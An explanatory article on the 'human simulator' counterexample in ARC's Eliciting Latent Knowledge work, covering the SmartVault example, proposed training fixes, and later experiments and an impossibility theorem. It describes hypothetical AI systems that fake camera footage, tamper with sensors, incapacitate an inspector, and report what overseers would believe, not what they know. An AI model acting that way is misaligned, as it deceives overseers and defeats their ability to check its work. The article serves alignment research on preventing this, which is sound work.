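# The human simulator: the main counterexample in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

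## What is the human simulator, and why does it fit the training data?

The human simulator is a hypothetical way for an AI system to answer questions. The system works out what a person looking at the available evidence would believe, and gives that belief as its answer. Its answers are therefore correct when people judge correctly and wrong when the evidence misleads them, even if the system has worked out what really happened. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and it is the main obstacle to eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Latent knowledge is whatever a model has worked out about the world that its ordinary outputs do not show.

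*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training an AI to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer, and the obstacle to solving it, the human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on the theory of alignment.

### The SmartVault

Eliciting Latent Knowledge uses the running example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work out how to operate all the actuators against a clever robber, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries out those actions. People rate many of these forecasts, and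 another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches through possible action sequences and carries out one whose forecast has a high predicted rating.

The search ranks plans by predicted video, not by what happens to the diamond, so a plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal scores the same as one that loses the diamond but shows the camera a picture of it. If protecting the diamond is hard and faking a convincing picture is easy, the search will tend to find plans that fake the picture, even without any intent to deceive. Reading the plan may not reveal this, because many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow.

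The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think that is sensible but refuse to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan may defeat any given set of sensors. They also think an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system is in an unstable position. A person sent to look is just another sensor, and in the worst case they consider, the AI incapacitates that person and writes the report itself.

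If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a robber has tampered with the camera, its internal state must somehow represent the tampering. Otherwise, it would have forecast an image of an empty pedestal. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* therefore proposes adding a reporter, a component that reads this internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner can ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the honest answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without learning how the theft worked.

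This remains an open problem at ARC. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later and explicitly personal overview by one of its researchers, still describes distinguishing actions that make the world good from actions that make the user think it is good as a real technical difficulty.

### Training on easy questions

The baseline strategy trains the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence, because nobody can supply reliable answers for the hard cases. A weak AI runs the vault, using plans simple enough that a person can follow everything from the video and the list of actions. Some of those plans include tampering, but only tampering that any viewer would notice. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The developers hope that it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over. They have some reason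 to hope so, because the predictor has already built up an understanding of the situation, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

To see whether the strategy can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net internally. A Bayes net is a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. One variable might represent whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the variables for the earlier footage and the planned actions to their known values, computes the joint probabilities of all the other variables given those values, and uses these to predict the later footage. The person who labels the training data has a different Bayes net. That person sees the whole episode, infers what probably happened, and answers each question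 using the variables relevant to it.

### The two reporters

Christiano had written the contrast in symbols earlier in 2021. Let S be the set of possible histories of the world as a person would describe them, in terms of objects and where they move. Let P be the person's prior probabilities over those histories, and let O(s) be the observations that a history s would produce. For a question q and observations ω (in the SmartVault, the footage before, the actions and the footage after), an idealized person answers:

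HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The inner part throws out every history that would not have produced ω and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. Answer then turns the resulting beliefs into a reply. A reporter that computes HumanAnswer is a human simulator. It uses only the observations and the predicted video from the predictor, and does the inference the person would do.

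The predictor has its own histories S′, its own prior P′ and its own observation function O′. Let c be a translation that takes each history in S′ to the matching history in S. The honest answer is then:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here the inference happens in the predictor's terms, c translates the result into human concepts, and then Answer produces a reply. A reporter that works this way is a direct translator. Suppose the predictor has one variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translation c searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match.

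That example is easy. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies learning this kind of map as the core difficulty. Learning the map becomes much harder under ontology mismatch, where the predictor's variables do not correspond in any simple way to human concepts.

Both reporters answer in terms of diamonds and robbers, but the direct translator relies on what the predictor has inferred, while the human simulator relies on what the person would infer. Only the direct translator can therefore report a fact that the person could not have inferred.

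Suppose there are 10,000 labelled training cases. The diamond visibly stays put in 9,000 of them, and a robber visibly carries it off in the other 1,000. The labeller and the predictor both get every case right. If each answer that disagrees with its label adds one unit of loss, the direct translator and the human simulator both have zero loss.

Suppose the strong AI proposes a plan that includes a long run of odd-looking writes to the camera's memory, which mean nothing to the person. Before seeing the predicted video, the person gives probability 0.5 to the diamond staying, 0.499999 to a theft that leaves an empty pedestal on camera, and 0.000001 to a theft that the camera somehow fails to show. The video shows a diamond, which rules out the visible theft and raises the probability that the diamond is safe to 0.5 / 0.500001, or about 0.999998. The human simulator therefore answers that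 the diamond is still there.

In the predictor's model, the memory writes corrupt the camera feed. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.02 to the diamond staying and 0.98 to a theft hidden by a false picture. Both possibilities lead to the same video, so seeing it doesn't change these probabilities, and the direct translator answers that the diamond is almost certainly gone. None of the 10,000 cases is relevant to this one.

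Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes the same point without probabilities. Two worlds can have identical video even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has taken it and hacked the camera in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds because it answers from the video alone, while the direct translator can answer yes in one and no in the other. Both reporters have the same loss on the training set, though, so which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases.

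### One wrong label

At best, the direct translator matches the human simulator's loss. Suppose that in one of the 10,000 episodes a robber swapped the diamond for a good fake, and the labeller missed it and wrote "still there". The direct translator answers correctly that the diamond is gone and incurs one unit of loss, an average of 0.0001 per case. The human simulator repeats the labeller's mistake, so its loss stays at zero and training favours it. The labels record what people believed, so a model of what people believe will fit them at least as well as the truth does.

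Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, had made this the centre of the problem years before. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines teaching an AI the concept "strawberry" by having one person put objects on a pedestal while another, User2, presses a button whenever a strawberry appears. User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf a strawberry. A sufficiently detailed model of User2 and the control-room floor can account for that label, but no fact about strawberries can. A concept fits the data better the closer it is to the button in the chain from strawberry to button press, and "whatever makes the button go down" fits best.

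The banana peel example also shows a limit of the argument when applied to the SmartVault. A labelling error unrelated to the video raises both reporters' loss equally, because simulating someone watching the video would not reproduce it. The human simulator gains an advantage only from systematic errors that follow from what the labeller saw, which unfortunately are the kind that good fakes produce.

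In 2021, Christiano contrasted an "intended" policy, which answers honestly to the best of the model's ability, with an "instrumental" one, which gives whatever answers achieve a low training loss. Label errors were one reason he gave for expecting the instrumental policy. He also worried that an AI that already has to predict people for its main task could reuse that ability to predict their answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* does not assume this reuse and lets the reporter model the person from scratch, so preventing the reuse would no longer remove the counterexample.

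Christiano and colleagues regard Yudkowsky's case as essentially the same counterexample as theirs, but they set label errors aside. They see many plausible ways to reduce the error rate until the training set contains no errors. They also think that even perfect labels might produce a human simulator, so cleaning the data might not be enough. And a method that reliably favoured the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate some errors. In the invented example, if the method favoured the direct translator by five units of loss, four wrong labels among the 10,000 would not change the result. How many errors are tolerable depends on the method, so it makes sense to look for the method first.

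This order of work is reasonable, but it leaves a demanding standard to meet later, since the report contemplates collecting a billion labels without a single mistake. Its suggestions for meeting that standard include penalizing an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than some alternative, training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might have gone wrong, and finding the few examples with an outsized effect on the reporter so that people can relabel or discard them. The authors had not tried to reach such low error rates, but they judged them achievable with realistic care.

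### The rules of the game

The argument so far is one round of a game ARC sets up between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, here the baseline. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, here one where the predictor and the person reason with different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it might produce instead. The builder can then ask for details to try to show that the breaker's story contradicts itself. If the story does, the breaker needs a new one; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. ARC hopes to end with either a strategy that nobody can break on paper or a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of.

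In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the builder's role and offered prizes for proposals that got past all the counterexamples it had listed so far. It received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in total.

A counterexample needs more than a wrong answer from the reporter. The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The model understands the question well enough if it can predict how people would use the words in almost any hypothetical case. Saying the diamond is safe is unambiguously wrong if a thief has quickly swapped it for a fake, but not if someone has replaced its carbon atoms one at a time over many years. The clearest sign that the model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts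 the visible consequences of an event while saying the event didn't happen. The human simulator in the SmartVault meets all three conditions, since it predicts the doctored video frame by frame and still reports that the diamond is safe.

ARC works on the worst case, so a single coherent failure is enough to reject a strategy, and the breaker does not have to argue that the story is likely. The counterexample shows that a human simulator is compatible with all the training data, but it gives no estimate of how often real training would produce one.

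Christiano and colleagues' main argument for the standard is that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could work well up to roughly human level and then fail quickly, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. They also expect theory to move faster under this standard, because a researcher can test many strategies on paper against a simple imagined world in the time it takes to run one experiment. Christiano put the chance that some strategy can meet such a standard at perhaps 50 percent.

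### Two objections

Real neural networks are not Bayes nets, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that any actual predictor would probably be a messy mix of heuristics, special-purpose models and methods nobody has thought of. But Bayes nets are a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world some of the time, so a strategy that is supposed to work however the predictor reasons should also work when it reasons this simply. The report adds that it would be strange if messiness made honesty easier to train, although it might delay the problem. A method that fails on a clean Bayes net with a billion parameters might not fail on a realistic model until it reaches a trillion, because most of that model's parameters are used for other things.

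*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also builds the counterexample without a diamond, in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People in that world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they talk about objects that they infer from the changing counts. A direct translator looks for the cell pattern behind each object, while a human simulator works from the counts alone. The predictor still reasons by assigning probabilities to histories and ruling some out, and the paper acknowledges that it is less obvious how far the argument extends to models that are not Bayesian at all. The example is a good reason to keep taking the counterexample seriously, but it doesn't show what a large neural network will actually learn.

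The other objection is that "knowledge" has no definition here. Eliciting Latent Knowledge gives no formal definition and says one is unlikely before someone solves the problem. Until then, it relies on human judgment, guided by a few informal signs. The fact in question should matter to the model's main task, some feature of the model's computation should track that fact reliably, and the tracking should be part of why the model does well. In the SmartVault, the predictor gets the video right because part of its computation follows the tampering, and that is hard to describe as anything other than knowing about it. A vague concept does little harm as long as every proposed strategy fails in cases this clear. According to the report, real arguments about whether a model "really knew" will probably start only when there are much better strategies than the ones it had, and reaching that point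 would be significant progress.

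## Can better training data rule it out?

The human simulator fits the baseline training set because every label is a judgment someone could reach from the video and the list of actions. A natural remedy is to collect cases in which an onlooker would be wrong but the labeller knows the truth. A reporter that copies the onlooker would be marked wrong on those cases, and the direct translator would not. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways of collecting them. They describe a more capable human simulator that also fits the new labels from the first two. For the third, they describe a case in which people may be unable to produce the labels at all.

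### An operator who tries to fool the observer

A trusted person could run the vault's actuators by hand, try to trick colleagues who are watching the video, and then label the episode. The operator is no cleverer than the observers but knows what the actions were meant to do. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right unless the operator fooled the AI too.

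The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a far more patient observer. It still reasons entirely in human concepts, but it checks all hundred vulnerabilities, finds that the plan uses number 9, and reports tampering. Perfect inference would take too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues assume only that the reporter does the best it can. That is enough to match the direct translator on the training set. If the predictor foresaw that the video would look normal despite the hack, it must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter making a similar effort can too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the direct translator also answers wrongly.

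The two reporters give different answers when the AI attacks through something that no person understands. Perhaps undiscovered physics causes transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocuous. Checking every vulnerability a person could think of will not find it. Training the reporter on operators' labels doesn't help either, even if the reporter learns to consider what the operator intended. A human operator could only have stumbled on such a plan by luck, so the simulated operator is as surprised as the observer.

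### Assistants that extend human understanding

If the problem is that people don't understand enough, AI systems could help them learn more. They could propose hypotheses, design experiments and explain the results until the operator knows enough physics to stage the transistor attack and label it correctly. A reporter that reasons within the old human understanding would then give wrong answers in training.

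The assistants would have to be trustworthy themselves. Several proposals try to ensure this by training AI systems only on tasks that break down into smaller and smaller subtasks, until a person can check the smallest ones directly. Christiano and colleagues see many possible problems with these proposals but assume they work, to see whether any difficulty would remain.

The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation required. The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Acquiring the same knowledge through experiments and explanations that people can follow may take much more computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second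 could easily take much more computation to train. ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the same AI with no safeguards, because developers would have a reason to skip a more demanding one. Within that limit, the assistants may not be able to teach people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that reasons as well as possible within the best human understanding achievable under that limit would then pass every test in training but miss any attack that depends on what people were not taught.

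This reply rests on an assumption that could prove false. Christiano and colleagues say that a builder could overturn it with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. The Alignment Research Center also says that a simulator of people with this much AI help might be too slow or complex for training to favour, or might answer every question correctly. Either claim would need a new argument. The counterexample is also weaker for a developer willing to pay several times the normal training cost.

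### Searching for a model that people could adopt

Imitative generalization tries to combine the efficiency of gradient descent with human judgment. Let z be a proposed change to a person's model of the world. The method searches for the z that maximizes

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible a person finds the change z. For each training episode i, xᵢ is the earlier footage and the actions, yᵢ is the later footage, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability the person would assign to yᵢ after adopting the change. Learned models replace the person during the search because there are too many candidates to judge by hand. The sum favours changes that predict well, and the first term penalises absurd theories that happen to fit the data. A person then adopts the highest-scoring z, uses it to operate the vault and labels the results.

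If the search uses the computation that would otherwise train the predictor, it should find a model about as good as the predictor's own. That would close the gap left by AI-assisted science. Christiano and colleagues call the method very speculative, but again assume it works.

The counterexample is ontology mismatch. The builder hopes that z will add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the model that predicts best has no node for the diamond. A person who adopted this model could predict the video very well and still have no way to tell whether the diamond was in the room. It would be even worse if the model kept a node called "diamond" but changed what it stood for, because the labeller might not notice.

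The usual illustration of a mismatch is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues do not expect this mismatch, and suspect that the translation would be relatively easy to find if it occurred. An AI might also predict society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's variables do not correspond to any recognizable abstraction. Their example in 2021 was large language models, in which people recognized some of the internal computation but did not recognize a great deal of it. They also found it plausible that AI systems think mostly in familiar concepts, and could not say whether mismatches made up 5 or 50 percent of the remaining difficulty.

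People might still learn to read an alien model once they had it. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens handing over the code of the simulation we live in. We might need tens of thousands of years to discover its rules unaided, but only a few to find which parts of the code correspond to tables and people, and the right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. If so, people's ability to recognize it could provide a training signal for the reporter. But nobody has described how people would recognize the right correspondence for an arbitrary model. Without that, a naive search for a reporter could again find a human simulator.

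### More sensors

Another option is to give the labeller evidence that the AI never had to predict, such as footage from extra cameras. In Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the breaker responds with a reporter that predicts the extra footage too and gives the answer a person would reach from all of it. This doesn't require exact information about which cameras exist, because the AI can predict what a camera would have shown if it were there.

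A more ambitious version trains a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of it, so that people can consult sensors they never installed. But every training example describes a sensor that somebody built. If the model can detect that a described sensor does not exist, it may infer that something strange has happened to the dataset and predict accordingly. Even an accurate prediction might not help, because an AI that finds and tampers with every sensor would have tampered with the hypothetical one too.

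### Ever better evaluators

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2022 contest proposed training on a series of evaluators, H(1), H(2), ..., H(N), each more careful or better informed than the one before. They hoped the model would extrapolate the trend to truthful answers. ARC objects that it might instead learn H(M) for some M greater than N, an evaluator better than any who supplied labels but still possible to fool. If simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating directly, nothing in the training favours the direct translator.

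Tagging each example with its evaluator's number, n, would help. H(3) makes mistakes that H(M) does not, so a model that always answered as H(M) would do badly on the examples tagged 3. The model has to learn how the answers depend on n, and the developers can then ask for the answer at an enormous n. But the simplest way to learn that dependence may be to model the process that produced the data. No real process produces data tagged with an enormous n, so the model may treat the tag as an accident and answer as if it were one.

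Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested a working relative of this idea. They put a description of the evaluator into each training prompt, and at deployment they describe a better evaluator than any the model met in training. One of their two experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. A user offers an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model says whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

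| | User's answer is right | User's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "correct" | the larger of 1 and s | s |
| Model says "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage from 33 to 100. At deployment the prompt gave 0 percent. Harris and colleagues compared this method with training without labels and with training on shuffled labels, using nine random seeds for each.

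With correct labels, the false-positive rate was 21.6 percent, compared with 47.9 percent without labels and 47.6 percent with shuffled ones. Accuracy was 73.8 percent with correct labels, 51.5 percent without labels and 48.4 percent with shuffled ones. These figures are averages, and the runs varied: six of the nine learned to follow the label, while three stayed as sycophantic as the original model. The original model had a false-positive rate of 47.4 percent and an accuracy of 52.6 percent. Those two figures add up to 100 percent, so it apparently agreed with nearly every user.

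The other experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing from four slanted perspectives, with the perspective labeled in each prompt, and then asked for an unbiased one. The model was even-handed in 64.8 percent of cases, compared with 49.8 percent when trained without labels and 49.4 percent with shuffled labels. It had scored 82.0 percent before training, so the labels recovered a little under half of what it lost when trained on the slanted data without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training texts and the closely related Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, which is one reason Harris and colleagues treat the results as showing only the direction of the effect.

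The method can steer a model with a label that was absent from training, but the arithmetic experiment is weak evidence about the human simulator. The truthful answer already earned the most whenever s was below 1, which was the case in about half of the training prompts, so training had already rewarded the behaviour that the new 0 percent label called for. The comparison without labels was also a weak test. When the user was wrong, agreeing earned s, which averages 1, and disagreeing earned 1, so on average the reward did not favour disagreeing.

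An evaluator who can't be swayed is always right about one-digit sums, so a model that simulates this evaluator would give the same answers as a model that reports the truth. To tell the two apart, an experiment would need facts that the model had worked out but that the evaluator described at deployment would still get wrong. Harris and colleagues acknowledge a version of ARC's objection in an appendix, where they discuss whether a model might discount a label describing an evaluation that could not really take place. They expect models to take such labels somewhat seriously, but are uncertain.

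### An impossibility theorem

In most of these proposals, training rewards agreement with an evaluator who is reliable on the training data but can be fooled elsewhere. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about this situation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards.

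The running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a question Q and measurements of temperature (M₁), rainfall (M₂) and wind speed (M₃), and gives an answer D. Sunshine (Y) affects the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from Y to them. Neither the AI nor its developers observe Y directly, so there is no arrow from Y to the reward U, and the developers can only reward answers about sunshine according to what they infer.

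Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. Honesty is easy to reward when the checking is reliable. Suppose a football referee earns a reward for each decision that an infallible video review confirms after the match. The referee's best policy is to make the call that seems most likely to be correct, even though a linesman's mistake will sometimes mislead the referee into a wrong call.

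For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honest and truthful answers are the same. Suppose the agent's observations determine the value of Y, so that a correct model of the world would give the true value a probability of 1. The agent's probabilities differ from the correct ones by an amount that shrinks as its performance approaches the best possible. Once that error is below one half, the agent gives the true value the highest probability, so its honest answer is correct. The proof assumes that the agent's answers affect only its reward, and that the best answers depend on what the world is like.

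Unpredictable mistakes by the evaluator don't necessarily remove the incentive to be honest. But if agents can learn to predict the mistakes, any agent that earns the highest possible reward will copy them. The human simulator does this when it copies a labeller who mistakes a fake diamond for the real one.

The impossibility theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Let S be the set of circumstances available for training; a hotter country or a station with a jammed wind gauge would count as different circumstances. An agent is robustly capable on S if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every circumstance in S. Suppose the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, and this guess is always right on S but wrong in some circumstance outside S. Then a training strategy that does not distinguish between agents that are robustly capable on S may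 produce an evaluation simulator (a human simulator whose evaluator need not be human) instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two goals. Let E be the answer the evaluator believes to be correct:

U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given the agent's observations, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

The evaluator makes no mistakes on S, so the same answers maximize both U and Ũ there. An agent that pursues Ũ everywhere earns the highest possible reward under U on S, so training may produce it. Outside S, it repeats the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the developers infer sunshine from warm, dry readings, and this works throughout training. If a volcano then fills the sky with ash, and the days stay warm and dry but turn dark, an agent pursuing Ũ would know about the ash and still report sunshine.

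The theorem depends mostly on its definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either one. Once the evaluation simulator is among the robustly capable agents, it follows almost immediately that training might produce it. In their abstract, they state the result more strongly, writing that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem shows only that good behaviour in training cannot by itself assure the developers that they have an honest agent. It does not rule out a learning algorithm that happens to favour honest agents every time, even with purely behavioural feedback.

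That still usefully generalizes ARC's argument. It applies to any training set that leaves out even one circumstance in which the evaluator would be wrong, whether the evaluator is an observer, an operator or a person with AI assistants. It also does not depend on ontology mismatch, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables. It does not cover strategies that are known to select some equally successful agents over others, such as by penalizing the reporter's complexity, or strategies that use feedback from the model's internals.

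The theorem also doesn't establish how likely an evaluation simulator is, and the experimental evidence is mixed. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a GPT-4-level model learned only from the labels of a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model closed a substantial part of the performance gap, so it did not simply copy the weaker model's mistakes. This is encouraging, although a weak model's mistakes may be harder to learn than the mistakes people make when a good fake deceives them.

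*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. The examples in the prompt were all obviously true or false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pre-training, models switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility rather than steadily improving.

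Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier successes in getting models to generalize from easy questions to hard ones may be partly due to convenient datasets, many of which had no feature more prominent than truth. They built datasets in which another feature was more prominent, as human opinion might be in the human simulator case. They also built some with unbalanced training examples and some with questions the model could not properly answer. None of the standard techniques they tested did reliably well on any of the three kinds of dataset, and combining techniques only partly helped.

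## Can a preference for simple or fast reporters favour honesty?

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, the training algorithm still might, by preferring one of them. The impossibility theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved leaves this open. The usual way to build in such a preference is a regularizer, an extra penalty on some property of the reporter. Training then minimizes

loss + λ · regularizer

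Here the loss counts wrong answers, the regularizer measures the unwanted property (size, for instance), and λ sets how much that property matters. Christiano and colleagues assume the labels contain no errors, so both reporters have zero loss and training favours the one with the smaller penalty, however small λ is.

The size of λ matters for other reasons. A larger λ lets the direct translator beat the human simulator despite more labelling mistakes, but if λ is too large, a useless reporter beats both. Take the 10,000 training cases with 1,000 visible thefts, and suppose (the figures are invented) that the penalty over the whole set is 3,000 for the direct translator, 3,500 for the human simulator and 10 for a reporter that always answers "still there". With λ at 0.1, the totals of errors plus weighted penalty are 300, 350 and 1,001, so the direct translator wins, and it would still win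 if the labels contained up to 49 mistakes that only the simulator copied. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 1,500, 1,750 and 1,005, so the reporter that always answers "still there" wins.

All of this assumes that the direct translator has the smaller penalty. The hard part is finding a property that makes this true.

### Complexity

A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, including the concepts, the relationships between them, and a procedure for drawing conclusions from evidence. A direct translator needs only a way to find each concept in the predictor, so a penalty on complexity might favour honesty. In Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode, this penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. They expect early stopping, which ends training before the reporter becomes complex, to have a similar effect.

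Developers could make a preference for simplicity favour honesty more strongly by training a reporter to answer only one question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need very few concepts, while the simulator would still need most of its model of human reasoning. A reliable answer to that one question would be useful because developers could then require a general reporter to agree with it.

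The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The human model stays the same size, so the simulator stays as simple as before, but translation gets more complex. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. This is easy to translate if the predictor represents solid bodies. If the predictor instead represents molecules, then atoms, then fields, the translator has to build up "person" through more and more layers. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic and can't go on forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they think translation could already be quite complex for existing deep learning models.

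The human model doesn't stay fixed either. The simulator that remains a counterexample even with better datasets imitates people who have as much AI help as the budget allows, and a bigger budget lets those people understand more. The counterexample therefore holds only if the complexity of translation grows faster than assisted human understanding, which is plausible but not obvious.

### Working it through in the Game of Life

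The Game of Life version makes the comparison more exact. People in that world infer objects from cell counts and sort them into a few kinds. Kind D is a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally, and kind E has 13 cells and moves in a straight line along the grid. "Active" regions grow and shrink at random and occasionally emit a D or an E.

Suppose someone asks how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for D, goes through the histories that the predictor considers possible, and adds up the probabilities of those with that pattern at that place and time. The human simulator converts each history into cell counts, works out the probability that a person who saw those counts would give to a D being there, and averages the results, weighted by the predictor's probabilities.

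As the objects get larger, the translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells, because it has to store every cell of each pattern. The simulator stores rules about how objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues assume that these grow more slowly. They also assume that the simulator's running time grows more slowly than the translator's, because the translator has to check every cell, while people who deal with larger objects also see the world more coarsely.

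Eliciting Latent Knowledge gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. For an object of n cells, the translator needs n bits and n steps, and the simulator needs 8,000 + 20√n bits and 50,000 + 50√n steps.

| Cells in the object | Translator, bits | Simulator, bits | Translator, steps | Simulator, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 8,400 | 400 | 51,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 55,000 |
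| 62,500 | 62,500 | 13,000 | 62,500 | 62,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 28,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

A complexity penalty favours the translator below 10,000 cells and the simulator above. A time penalty does the same, but with the threshold at 62,500. Between those sizes the two penalties favour different reporters, and the result depends on how heavily the developers weight each one. Other constants would move the thresholds, but a quantity that grows in proportion to n will eventually exceed one that grows more slowly. The argument doesn't establish which side of the thresholds a real neural network would be on.

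### Computation time

The times in the table are based on the assumption that human-style inference takes little time, which may be wrong. The translator can reuse the predictor's inference, but the simulator has to do its own, even to answer a single question. This suggests penalizing the reporter for the time it takes to answer. In practice, developers would calculate that time from the network's architecture and input, because gradient descent needs a quantity it can differentiate.

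A very large predictor is a problem for penalizing time too. If it has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to look at many of them to answer almost any question. But the simulator in this counterexample does the best inference it can, so its workload isn't fixed either. The translator saves time by reusing the predictor's inference, and that saving can keep growing as AI systems get bigger. Time therefore looks like a better thing to penalize than complexity, where the translator's saving can never exceed the size of the human model.

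The breaker now has to claim that the training questions are fairly easy. If a modest amount of inference gets them all right, the simulator doesn't need to do more, and a large enough predictor again makes translation the slower option. A hard inference problem doesn't help the builder if the predictor can't solve it either. For example, recovering a message from its encrypted form can take a prohibitive amount of computation, but then the predictor can't read the message and both reporters get the question wrong. The builder needs questions that the predictor has already used a lot of computation to work out, that people can label correctly, and that a simulator could answer only by repeating that computation. Translation also has to be an efficient way of saving time, compared with any other shortcut the simulator might take.

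Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample leaves "much more hope" than the ones before it. They can't rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage, so the breaker's case depends on the unproven claim that no such dataset exists. They would also settle for the best reporter using direct translation somewhere in its working, even if it weren't honest. Developers would then have found a task that calls for translation, which Christiano and colleagues think may be the hardest part of the problem.

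It would be a mistake, though, to rely on speed alone.

 

A strong enough time penalty favours a table of memorized answers, which is fast but useless on new cases. Preventing this also requires a complexity penalty, which could favour the human simulator because translation may be more complex than simulation.

### Reading what the predictor works out last

The predictor computes the predicted video last. The facts about the diamond should already be available among the variables it computed earlier, so a reporter that depends on the video is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads, plus any computation it does itself. Without the second part of the penalty, a reporter could avoid nearly all of it by reading only the inputs, which take almost no computation to produce, and redoing the predictor's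 work itself.

In their pseudocode, the reporter receives the random numbers used to generate the predictor's internal state, rather than the finished state itself. It has to recompute any variable it uses, so an ordinary time penalty is high for reporters that use late variables.

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera in minute 3 and leaves with the diamond, and in minute 9 the screen rips. The person watching sees the rip and correctly answers that the diamond is gone. The direct translator can give that answer once the predictor has reached minute 3. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor reaches minute 9, because its answer is based on what the person will believe, and that depends on whether any clue appears.

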